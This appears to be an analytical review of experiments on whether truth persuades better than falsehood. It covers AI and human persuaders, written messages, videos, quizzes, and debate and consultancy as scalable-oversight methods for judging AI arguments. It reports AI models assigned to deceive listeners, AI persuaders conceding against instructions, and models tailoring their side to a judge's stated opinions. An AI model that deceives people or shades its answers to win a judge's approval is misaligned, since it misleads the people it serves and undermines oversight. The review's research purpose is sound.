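When a study selects the answers a listener is most confident in, that confidence tends to fall on remeasurement through regression to the mean. Because the persuader argues against the listener's answer, this drift looks like successful persuasion. It needn't create a truth advantage, because the drift can be nearly equal in both directions. With the trial run's accuracy and confidence, average credence in the true answers would be about 48 per cent. At a reliability of 0.7, a listener who is 90 per cent confident in the wrong answer would drift 13 points toward the truth, and one who is 90 per cent confident in the right answer would drift 14 points away from it.

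The symmetry disappears if confidence is steadier when people are right. Suppose that when people answer again, those who were right keep 80 per cent of their distance from the average, while those who were wrong keep only 60 per cent. The first group would drift 9 points toward the false answer and the second 17 points toward the true one. This would create a spurious truth advantage of 8 points, more than half of the 14-point advantage among confident listeners in the pooled analysis. The hints are evidence against such a large drift, subject to the limits already described.

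There is independent evidence that the same rating can correspond to different beliefs. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) asked students general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The students then saw either the true answer or a plausible false one in red, and had to recall it later. After a wrong answer, students remembered the true answer better if they had been more confident in their mistake. After a right answer, greater confidence didn't help them remember a false one, and in the fourth experiment it made them slightly worse at it.

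In the third and fourth experiments, students also saw false words after some of their wrong answers. They also remembered these words better when they had been more confident in the wrong answer. People who were wrong therefore seemed open to any replacement, true or false, while people who were right resisted. Metcalfe and Eich conclude that people know more about whether their answers are true than their reported confidence shows. In the pooled persuasion data, confidence similarly protected listeners who were right but hardly protected those who were wrong.

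The students may have remembered a word without believing it, and they answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options. But this asymmetry appeared without any conversation, which raises doubts about whether discussion is needed. One possible reason for the difference is that knowledge supports the correct answer more often on general knowledge questions than on puzzles built to mislead intuition.

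If confident listeners who are right hold firmer beliefs, a falsehood must overcome more resistance than a truth, even when both start at the same point on the slider. The truth advantage would still show that these listeners are harder to mislead, but not that the persuaders for the truth had better arguments. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance to persuasion, so it is not much help here. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire.

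Researchers could let listeners bet on their answers to check how firmly they believe them. If the bets predict resistance to persuasion better than confidence ratings do, adjusting only for the ratings doesn't fully control for starting beliefs.

### When the persuader gives up

The AI sometimes abandoned a false answer, although it was instructed never to do so. Jones and colleagues call this a concession. The AI conceded in 8.0 per cent of conversations in which it defended a falsehood, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. When the listener and the AI disagreed at the start, the AI succeeded 71 per cent of the time if it held firm and 8 per cent of the time if it conceded.

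Nearly half of the AI's concessions came on one question, about a jar of sourdough starter that doubles daily. An AI told to defend the false answer, day 5, conceded 54 per cent of the time, presumably because it's hard to explain how the jar could take five days to go from half full to full. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. The AI also conceded more often to people who disagreed with it at the start, giving up a falsehood in 11.0 per cent of those conversations, compared with 2.6 per cent of conversations with people who agreed.

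The pooled analysis of 677 conversations contained only 12 concessions. Removing them raised success for falsehoods from 71 to 73 per cent and left success for truths at 81 per cent, so the overall truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Also removing the few conversations in which the AI never argued for its assigned answer made almost no difference. The link between confidence and the truth advantage became stronger, so concessions don't explain why confident listeners resisted falsehoods.

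Jones and colleagues treat the estimate without concessions as a lower limit, because a concession may mean that the listener had understood the problem and was beyond persuading. This is plausible for many cases, but about a fifth of the AI's concessions came in its first message, before a listener could have worn it down. The effect on the results is small in any case. If about half of the 677 conversations were on the false side, success for falsehoods would have been about 71 per cent if the AI had persisted and persuaded none of the 12 listeners, and 74 per cent if it had persuaded all of them, giving a truth advantage of between 7 and 10 points.

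For Experiment 4, the researchers dropped the six questions on which the AI had conceded most, including the sourdough one, and GPT-5 then conceded in none of its 702 conversations. Dropping these questions made the comparison cleaner, but it also removed falsehoods that were especially hard to defend, which may have made the truth advantage smaller than it would be on the full set. Human persuaders still conceded in 6.4 per cent of conversations on the reduced set.

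### The truth or the persuader's own opinion

An AI that defends a true answer is usually also defending the answer it would give if it weren't assigned a side. Jones and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the model already leaning toward it. Models may be more persuasive when they argue for the answer they would have given anyway. If so, true answers would lose their advantage on any question where training had left the model with the wrong answer or a developer had deliberately biased it.

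Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue more persuasively for opinions they already hold. They used 145 questions without an agreed right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their opinions several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against those opinions, and another model chose the winner. All four won more often when defending the side they already favoured.

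This suggests that a model can have an advantage when it argues for the side it favours, even where truth plays no part. But the judging model may have had the same leanings. In debates where both sides argued at once, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85 per cent of the time, regardless of which debater defended it. When a different model compared individual arguments without being told which side each argument's author favoured, it rated those against the author's opinion as clearer and more relevant. The winning side may therefore have matched the judge's views without having better arguments.

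Human persuaders can help to separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the persuader believing it, because they often believe a wrong answer. In Experiment 4, they answered all the questions before the researchers assigned them a side, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. In the fifth conversation, they succeeded 50 per cent of the time when they defended their own answer and 48 per cent when they argued against it. Sincerity therefore made little overall difference, though it did seem to change how much it helped to be arguing for the true answer.

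| Human persuader's own first answer | Success for true answers | Success for false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the assigned answer | 56% | 43% |
| The opposite of the assigned answer | 74% | 26% |

People did worst when they defended a false answer after getting the question right. They may find it hard or uncomfortable to argue for an answer they believe is false. The difference between the rows narrowly missed significance in the fifth conversation (p = 0.051) but was significant across all disagreements (p = 0.03). Each cell has only about 30 conversations.

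In the bottom row, the persuader and listener began with the same answer, because both disagreed with the one the persuader was assigned. When both were right, the question was probably easier than average and the false answer harder to believe, which could explain part of the 26 per cent. This can't explain the 74 per cent, where both began with the same wrong answer. The truth probably sounded unlikely to those listeners, yet they still accepted it most of the time.

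Across the whole experiment, people defending a true answer did about as well whether they had first got the question wrong (57 per cent) or right (55 per cent). Defending a true answer can therefore help a human persuader who didn't believe it at first. Testing this with an AI would require questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

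## Experiments with written messages, recorded videos and quizzes

In the conversation experiments, "true" described the answer a persuader defended, whatever reasons she gave for it. She could defend the true answer, day 9, while pretending to own a bakery, or defend the false answer, day 5, using only accurate remarks. Researchers who compare truth with falsehood may therefore be varying either the truth of the message or the truth of its conclusion. Three studies from 2025 made this comparison in different ways and got different results on how much truth helps. They also differ in how much information they provide about listeners' starting beliefs.

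### Written messages

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 4,607 participants. In two experiments, the writer's task was to convince people of a claim with a short message, and in the other two it was to capture as much attention as possible. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other. The researchers randomly assigned writers to use information they believed was true, to use information they believed was false, or to write whatever they liked. Other people then read and rated the messages.

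*New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports that in all four experiments, readers found messages that were meant to be true more persuasive than false ones. The true messages also moved belief further toward the claim, while false messages often left readers believing the claim less than before. Writers who were free to use true or false content mostly told the truth, and readers rated their persuasive messages nearly as truthful as those from writers told to be accurate.

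It isn't clear from the abstract or from Setionago's article whether readers rated the claims before they read the messages, or whether the claims behind the true and false messages were equally believable. If all the writers defended the same claims, random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because readers of true and false messages would start, on average, with the same belief and the same room to be persuaded. If writers picked their own claims, those who had to use false information may have picked false claims, which would bring back the difference in starting beliefs.

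Even with identical claims, the information in the messages may not have been equally plausible, which could explain why false messages lowered belief. A weak argument has an L of about 1 and leaves belief unchanged. A message lowers belief only if it counts as evidence against its own claim. An unbelievable reason can do that, because the reader may wonder why the writer had nothing better to offer.

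Suppose a reader is 60 per cent confident in a claim. She thinks that someone defending a true claim would offer an absurd reason 20 per cent of the time, and someone defending a false claim 50 per cent of the time. An absurd reason then has a likelihood ratio L of 0.4 and lowers her confidence to 37.5 per cent. The argument might have been good if she had believed its premise. A less obvious falsehood, such as a wrong statistic that she can't check, might have persuaded her as well as a true one. People told to use false information may well choose something blatant because that is the easiest way to follow the instruction.

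Fay and colleagues found that persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed to readers, which fits this explanation. But the same readers rated both truthfulness and persuasiveness, so some may have rated a message as truer because it had already convinced them. In a cleaner test, a separate group would rate how believable each piece of information is without seeing the claim it supports, and researchers would then compare true and false messages whose information was rated equally believable.

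The drop in belief after false messages is also harder to interpret than the gap between true and false messages, because some of the drop may be drift. Drift would affect readers of both kinds of message equally, so it wouldn't change the gap. The messages written without constraints can't serve as a baseline for drift, because they were also meant to persuade.

The earlier version of the study, *Truth Wins*, ended with the claim that "in the marketplace of ideas, truth wins". The published version says only that truth has a competitive edge. The milder wording is better, since the experiments mainly show that people who try to persuade with information they know to be false are less persuasive. But people who argue for a false conclusion often believe it or have some true facts to cite.

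### Recorded videos

*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) found almost no advantage for truth. The researchers asked 100 students at the University of California, San Diego, to record two 30-second videos each. For one video, the student saw a headline and picture from the *New York Times* and described the event. For the other, the student saw a blank screen and could make up a news event or admit there was nothing to see. Students could earn $10 for convincing a viewer that they were describing real news, so nearly all made something up. The researchers kept every video in the analysis.

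Each of 193 viewers then watched 20 of the 200 videos, guessed which students were telling the truth, and was paid for accuracy. Viewers believed 56 per cent of the true videos and 52 per cent of the false ones, a truth advantage of 4 percentage points. The students had expected them to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones. On average, their predictions were roughly right for the lies but too high for the true statements.

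Even the 4-point truth advantage is uncertain, because there were only 100 videos of each kind, with about 19 viewers each. If the videos' real success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent interval for the advantage runs from about −1 to 9 points.

Viewers didn't rate anything before a video began, but they knew that half of the videos in the study were true. A viewer who knew nothing else should therefore start at 50, with equal room to move in either direction. The choice between points and log-odds makes little difference because both success rates are close to 50.

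However, a starting belief of 50 makes sense only until the student says what the news is. If she describes an airliner crash, the viewer can consider how often airliners crash and whether he remembers this one. The researchers took consecutive front-page headlines that came with a picture, and they chose this rule before seeing any headlines, so they couldn't favour believable events. But the students who lied could invent whatever they thought people would believe.

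This difference could make the true stories harder to believe, because events often reach a front page by being unusual, whereas a student can make up an event as ordinary as they like. It could also make the true stories easier to believe, because viewers may have heard about the real events. A gap of 4 points might therefore be the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia could check this by giving new people a one-line summary of each event and asking how likely it is to be real. These ratings would measure how plausible each of the 200 stories is without the video.

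Most people seem to expect a larger truth advantage than the videos showed. In a survey of 1,011 Americans, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described a car seller who tells a buyer that no dog has travelled in the car. On average, respondents thought the buyer would believe this 46 per cent of the time if it was true and 27 per cent if it was a lie. The gap was just as large for someone praising a friend's essay, and larger for a guest praising a meal.

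Expecting the truth to persuade better may affect which side persuaders choose. In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to record a true video or a false one. When either video paid $10 if a viewer believed it, 94 per cent chose the true one. When a false video that was believed paid $20, 67 per cent still chose the true one. But when the false video paid $20 whether or not anyone believed it, only 18 per cent did. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that many people tell the truth partly because they think it persuades better.

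That may be so, but removing the need to persuade also made lying more profitable. The first group's expectations made a lie worth $10.20 on average (51 per cent of $20) and the truth $6.70, a difference of $3.50. With guaranteed payment, the difference was $10. Even students who thought lies and truths were equally convincing would therefore have had more reason to lie in that version. The researchers' own explanation of the choices requires an aversion to risk and a moral reluctance to lie, as well as the students' expectations.

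### A quiz with a control group

The quiz in which people working alone got about 70 per cent of the answers right comes from *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In this experiment, the persuader argued for either a true or a false answer and could say anything to support it.

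Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus. In a follow-up, the persuader was another model, DeepSeek v3, and a new group answered alone.

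The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each condition, followed by three scores calculated from those percentages. In each pair, the first number is for truthful persuasion and the second for deceptive persuasion.

| Persuader | Alone | Truthful | Deceptive | Raw change | Headroom share | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 12.2, 15.1 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.69, 0.65 |
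| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 7.8, 7.8 | 0.26, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 8.3, 17.5 | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.80 |

Whether truthful or deceptive persuasion had the larger effect depends on how the effect is scored. In points, deception had the larger effect for both AI systems and tied with truth for humans. As a share of headroom, truthful persuasion had the larger effect for all three. In log-odds, the two effects were nearly equal for Claude and humans, but deception had a clearly larger effect for DeepSeek. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent interval for the advantage of truth over deception, in points, of −9 to 4 for Claude and −17 to −1 for DeepSeek, so only DeepSeek's larger effect for deception is hard to attribute to chance.

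When a human persuader defended an answer, quiz takers chose it 78.0 per cent of the time if it was right and 37.6 per cent if it was wrong. This gap of 40.4 percentage points is the same as the gap between right and wrong answers among people who worked alone.

The headroom shares mean that Claude's truthful persuasion corrected a net 41 of every 100 answers that people would have got wrong alone, while its deceptive persuasion turned a net 22 of every 100 that they would have got right into wrong ones. The larger effect of truthful persuasion looks like the advantage that Jones and colleagues found when persuaders opposed a listener's answer. But they compared equally confident listeners, and in the quiz the people who were right may have been much surer than those who were wrong.

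A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce these results even if truth had no advantage. Suppose people working alone get half the questions right 95 per cent of the time and the other half 45 per cent of the time, an average of 70 per cent. On every question, a persuader for either side multiplies by 2.72 the odds that a quiz taker will choose that side's answer. Average accuracy would be 83.5 per cent after truthful persuasion and 55.3 per cent after deceptive persuasion, close to Claude's 82.4 and 55.1. The headroom shares would be 0.45 and 0.21, even though the two sides are equally persuasive.

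Even log-odds would show a truth advantage in this example (0.78 compared with 0.63), because the conversion comes after averaging over questions with very different amounts of room for persuasion. Someone could avoid this by using the study's public data to calculate each question's score before averaging.

Some quiz questions were easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and whether Alexander Hamilton was a Founding Father or a Formula One driver. On these, truthful persuaders could hardly improve on what people already knew. On other questions, people may have leaned toward the false answer before any persuasion. For example, the statement that Ederle is the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel is false only because Gertrude Ederle was a woman, so someone who recognises the name may well call it true.

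The wrong answers also gave persuaders unequal material. For one set of 18 questions, the researchers made up wrong answers that often referred to things that don't exist. When Claude argued that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, it could add that the alternative, *The Ballet of the Swan*, wasn't a real painting. A persuader arguing for the invented painting had no true facts to cite about it. On this set, persuaders arguing for the truth may have had better arguments mainly because of how the researchers wrote the questions.

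Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy of about 70 per cent left less room to improve than to decline. They suggest choosing questions that about 50 per cent of people answer correctly. This would help if accuracy were close to 50 per cent on each question, not just on average.

Another set of 18 questions in the main study asked about the near future, for example whether the Tesla share price would be higher in two weeks. Persuaders saw only the recent trend, and the AI's instructions told it to treat the outcome it considered more likely as the correct answer. "Truthful" persuasion on these questions therefore meant defending a prediction, while the researchers scored accuracy by what happened. If the predictions were right three quarters of the time, persuasion in either direction would change measured accuracy by only half as many points as it shifted people's answers.

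### More time and growing suspicion

The control group removes the head start, but it also had a shorter minimum time per question. People working alone could move on after 20 seconds, whereas those with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra time to think raised accuracy by 2 points in both persuasion groups, the measured truth advantage would be 4 points too high. Making the control group wait just as long would fix this.

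Quiz takers also met the same persuader ten times and had been told that its help might not be useful. Claude's success in defending wrong answers fell by 1.58 percentage points with each question. Its success in defending right answers fell by 0.45 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, while human persuaders showed no decline for either right or wrong answers.

The average therefore hides a change over the course of the quiz. If accuracy without persuasion didn't depend on the order of the questions, the fitted slopes put Claude's effect at about 14 points for truth and 22 for deception on the first question, and about 10 and 8 on the last. The truth advantage would go from −8 to 2 points within a single quiz, with no change in the quality of the arguments.

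Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the AI after catching it in a falsehood. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They later chose Claude's answer 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for people without such an experience. This gap partly reflects selection, because the first group included more knowledgeable people who would have resisted anyway. But knowledgeable people should also have resisted human persuaders, and people who had such an experience with a human chose the persuader's answer almost as often as those who hadn't (59.1 against 60.0 per cent). Distrust is therefore a reasonable explanation, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

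If this explanation is right, some of the truth advantage in a long series of questions comes from the persuader's record on earlier questions. A listener would not have that reason to suspect a persuader who lied only once, on a question the listener knew nothing about.

### True messages and true conclusions

The sourdough question shows that a true message can argue for a false conclusion, and a false message for a true one. Each cell in the table contains an invented argument.

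| | Defends day 9 (true) | Defends day 5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate message | "It doubles daily, so it was half as big one day earlier." | "Half of 10 is 5." |
| Inaccurate message | "A baker measured this starter and found it half as big on day 9." | "It grows by the same amount every day." |

Fay and colleagues compared the top row with the bottom row. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the left column with the right and let persuaders use either row. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia compared the top left cell with the bottom right, because a student who describes a news event also asserts the conclusion that it happened. When Costello and colleagues required accurate arguments on both sides, they compared the two cells in the top row.

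An advantage for accurate messages leads to an advantage for true conclusions only if people defending false conclusions run short of accurate things to say and can't invent believable claims instead. Persuaders in the quizzes were free to invent claims, and they misled people about as well as they informed them, at least when measured in points. This is compatible with what Fay and colleagues found, because readers may reject information that sounds false and still accept a false conclusion from someone who invents claims carefully.

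The source of the falsehoods also affects how persuasive they seem. The writers picked false information because their instructions required it, and the students were paid to make their invented events believable. In the quiz, persuaders had to argue for wrong answers supplied by the researchers, some of them absurd, such as an invented racing driver called Alexander Hamilton. Falsehood seems less persuasive when the claims are obviously untrue, and more persuasive when they are dull, believable news stories.

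Only the quiz shows what people would have answered without a persuader, so its results can be converted from one score to another. The nearest equivalent would be the ratings of one-line summaries for the videos, and two ratings of each claim with nothing to read in between for the written messages.

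## Debates decided by a judge

In most of the experiments so far, each listener heard only one side. The judge in a debate hears persuaders for both answers before picking a winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one persuader, the consultant, defends an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. Half of the consultants defend the true answer and half the false one.

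### What a debate cancels and what it leaves

In a debate, the true and false sides face the same judge with the same starting belief. If they write each round simultaneously, neither can reply to the other within that round. Speaking order may matter. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that taking turns favoured the second debater, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, saw no significant difference between taking turns and writing simultaneously.

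The judge's starting belief still affects the verdict. A Bayesian judge multiplies her odds on the true answer by the strength of the case for it and divides them by the strength of the case for the false one:

final odds = starting odds × (L of the true side / L of the false side)

If both sides argue equally well, their strengths cancel and the judge's belief doesn't change. A judge who starts with a credence of 70 in the true answer stays at 70 and declares its defender the winner, although that debater argued no better than the other. The change in the judge's log-odds equals ln(L of the true side) − ln(L of the false side), which is the truth advantage in log-odds, so in this example it is zero. Researchers can therefore measure the truth advantage from a single debate if they know what the judge believed beforehand.

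In consultancy, the same judge hears only one side. With equally strong arguments (an L of 2.72), her credence in the true answer rises to 86.4 if she hears the case for it and falls to 46.2 if she hears the case against it. The average is 66.3, lower than the 70 she started with. She sides with whichever consultant she hears, so her verdict is right half the time. After a debate it is always right, so debate beats consultancy by 50 percentage points in accuracy, even though the arguments for the true answer were no stronger. If she had started at 50, equally strong arguments would have left her average credence at 50 in both formats.

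### Hidden stories and tempting wrong answers

Two early experiments kept judges' starting beliefs near 50 per cent by asking about stories the judges had not read. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The false answer was the wrong option that earlier readers had most often labelled the best distractor. Before the arguments began, judges' credence was between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates.

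Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate between people and 74 per cent after a consultancy with a person (p = 0.04). Starting beliefs were so close to 50 that prior plausibility can't explain much of either figure. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, accuracy was 78 per cent after debate and 80 per cent after consultancy. The comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI persuaders several months into the study.

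If half the consultants defend each answer, the truth advantage in success rates is twice the judges' accuracy minus 100. Human consultants therefore had a truth advantage of about 48 points, and GPT-4 had one of about 60. GPT-4's advantage was larger because it defended false answers so poorly. It convinced judges of only 13 per cent of them, far below the half that judges might have accepted by guessing, and of 74 per cent of the true answers. Human consultants did better with both, convincing judges of 40 per cent of the false answers and, by calculation, about 88 per cent of the true ones.

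Michael and colleagues also used a score that adjusts for the starting belief, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the judge's final credence in the true answer to her initial credence. Debates between people gained 0.09 bits per round on this score, while the other three conditions gained 0.01 or less. These differences are larger than those in accuracy because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge who starts at 50 per cent and always finishes 95 per cent sure of one answer gains 0.25 bits on average if she is right 84 per cent of the time, but only 0.08 if she is right 80 per cent.

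In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection, again with the most tempting wrong answer, but had language models do all the arguing. They also measured how well judges did without a persuader or access to the story.

| Judge | Correct without a persuader | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
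| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model did no better than chance on its own, so prior knowledge can't explain its 76 per cent accuracy with debate. People did modestly better than chance on their own, perhaps because some wrong answers sounded unlikely even to someone who had not read the story. Debate still raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points.

### Performance gap recovered

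Khan and colleagues also reported how much of the possible improvement each format achieved:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the procedure − accuracy of an uninformed judge) / (accuracy of an informed judge − accuracy of an uninformed judge)

The uninformed judge sees only the question and its two answers, while the informed judge also reads the story. The share of the accuracy gap between them that a method recovers is a headroom share, with the informed judge's accuracy as the upper limit instead of 100 per cent. The language model judge got 48 per cent right when uninformed, 76 per cent with debate and 92.5 per cent when informed, so debate recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63 per cent of the gap. Consultancy recovered 13 per cent. On a larger set of questions, Khan and colleagues also reported that debate recovered about 60 per cent.

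The upper limit is less certain for people, because Khan and colleagues did not test human judges who had read the stories. Earlier readers had scored 89 per cent on a broader set of questions, and the researchers treated that score as a lower bound. Debate recovered 97 per cent of the gap if the limit is 89 per cent, but only 70 per cent if informed judges would have answered every question correctly.

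If the same judges answer the same questions, the denominator is the same for every procedure, so this score ranks procedures exactly as accuracy does. It is less reliable for comparing judges or subjects. If an uninformed judge is 85% accurate and an informed one is 90% accurate, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the score by 20 percentage points.

### Does the truth gain more from skill?

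Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. They optimised debaters mainly by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. They gave each debater an overall Elo rating and separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage grew with overall skill. Judges also became more accurate as debaters improved. In consultancy, however, optimisation helped persuaders more when they defended incorrect answers, and judges became less accurate.

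The growth of the correct side's advantage with debater skill is better evidence than the advantage itself, which could come from judges' starting beliefs. Elo ratings are a log-odds scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If judges start with a credence of 70% in the true answer, that belief adds ln(7/3) to the log-odds, or about 147 Elo points, for anyone who defends it. Weak and strong debaters would get the same advantage, so starting beliefs can't explain an advantage that increases with skill, provided judges give those beliefs the same weight at every skill level.

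Skilled debaters may have gained more from defending the true answer because the story gave them more to quote. A tool checked quotations and marked the genuine ones, so judges had some evidence they could trust. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed quotations and rose when they allowed only quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They also noticed that their models often conceded when defending incorrect answers, which would exaggerate the benefit of truth.

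Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, most of which had no hidden article. When a question had several wrong options, they picked one at random instead of the most tempting one. All five debaters had an advantage when defending correct answers. On text questions without a hidden article, such as mathematics and science problems, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

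This pattern would appear if judges leaned toward the true answer from the start, and on those questions they often knew the answer already. The judge in the tournament, Gemini Pro 1.5, was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. Among weaker judges, GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 did not change significantly and Gemma 7B did worse. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, but if judges leaned toward the truth, this would happen even when the arguments on both sides were equally strong. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because half the time its judges hear only the wrong side.

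### When persuaders choose their answer

Assigned consultancy makes persuaders defend false answers half the time, which an ordinary AI assistant wouldn't do. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it would choose, and open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other has to argue against it. For both, they reused existing conversations, keeping those in which the persuader's assigned answer matched the answer it gave when asked directly.

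In these formats, judges can be accurate just because the persuader is. Suppose a persuader chooses the true answer with probability q:

accuracy = q × success for true answers + (1 − q) × (1 − success for false answers)

In the experiments, q was 88 per cent when the persuader had an article to consult, 84 per cent on text questions without one and 71 per cent on questions with images. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of what she hears, whether true or false, can't tell a good argument from a bad one. She is right 50 per cent of the time in assigned consultancy, but 77 per cent of the time in open consultancy with a q of 84 per cent.

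*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the extreme example of a judge who believes everything the AI tells her. Because today's models are mostly truthful, she would score very well while providing no supervision.

Looking only at the conversations in which the persuader chose wrongly skews the sample toward hard questions, because a strong model tends to be wrong about questions that judges also find hard. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did about equally well with open and assigned consultants when the consultant defended the correct answer, but worse with open consultants when it defended an incorrect one. They suggest question difficulty as the reason. To compare the two sides fairly, researchers have to use the same questions for both, as assigned consultancy does. Persuaders may also choose the answer a judge wants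 to hear. In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge's described opinions over the side the models themselves had favoured.

Open debate helped most when the persuader was wrong. Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted the persuader's mistakes. When a second debater argued back, judges caught many more of these mistakes but also rejected more correct answers.

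Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the second debater choose its side too. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. One solver was right on 74 per cent of its problems, so a judge that approved all its solutions would have been 74 per cent accurate. To avoid rewarding such a judge, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores, and which would give that judge 0.42 out of 1.

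Critics raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Critics helped only where they were better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

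### The agent score difference

Developers who want to train a system on judges' verdicts need to know whether telling the truth will earn it more approval. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this by running a procedure twice, once with the AI defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one:

agent score difference = ln(p-true) − ln(p-false)

Here p-true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p-false is her probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29.

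This score depends partly on the judge's starting belief. If nobody argues and she has a credence of 70 in the true answer, the score is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. After the equally strong arguments that take her to 86.4 for the truth or 53.8 for the falsehood, it falls to ln(0.864 / 0.538), or 0.47. With an L of 10 on each side, it would be 0.17, because both probabilities approach 1. When judges lean toward the truth and both sides are equally persuasive, the score therefore falls as the arguments get stronger, and it is highest if neither side argues at all.

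This makes sense for a measure of incentives. A system that wants approval can get it more easily by defending what the judge already believes, and if it can talk her into anything, it has little reason to prefer the truth. But someone who wants to know what the procedure adds has to subtract the score the judge would have produced without it. With a starting credence of p0 in the true answer, this gives:

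added score difference = ln(p-true / p0) − ln(p-false / (1 − p0))

In the example, the result is 0.47 − 0.85, or −0.37 when calculated from the unrounded values. Here, hearing a single persuader weakens the incentive to tell the truth. The next table adds a case in which the truth has better arguments, with an L of 4 against 2.72 for the false answer. The judge starts at 70 in every case.

| | Average credence in the truth | Agent score difference | Added score difference |
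|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody argues | 70.0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Consultancy, equal arguments | 66.3 | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| Debate, equal arguments | 70.0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Consultancy, better arguments for the truth | 68.3 | 0.52 | −0.33 |
| Debate, better arguments for the truth | 77.4 | 1.23 | 0.39 |

For debate, the last column is the truth advantage in log-odds. When identical debaters argue simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so p-false is 1 − p-true and the agent score difference equals the judge's final log-odds. Subtracting the judge's starting log-odds leaves the effect of the arguments.

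For consultancy, the last column is negative even when the truth has the better arguments, because a probability that starts at 70 per cent can't grow by as large a factor as one that starts at 30. To compare the arguments in consultancy, researchers need the log-odds of both probabilities, and they have to subtract the starting log-odds twice, because the judge's lean helped one side and hurt the other:

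truth advantage = ln(p-true / (1 − p-true)) − ln(p-false / (1 − p-false)) − 2 × ln(p0 / (1 − p0))

This gives 0 for the equal arguments and 0.39 for the better ones, as in the debates.

The difference matters for interpreting the one small experiment in the 2025 paper, which used 100 mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate had the highest agent score difference, and consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking with the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But if the judge already leaned toward the right answers, consultancy could score lower than the judge alone even if the true side had better arguments. Persuaders also had an unusually high average score in consultancy, and when both sides persuade more, the difference between them tends to shrink.

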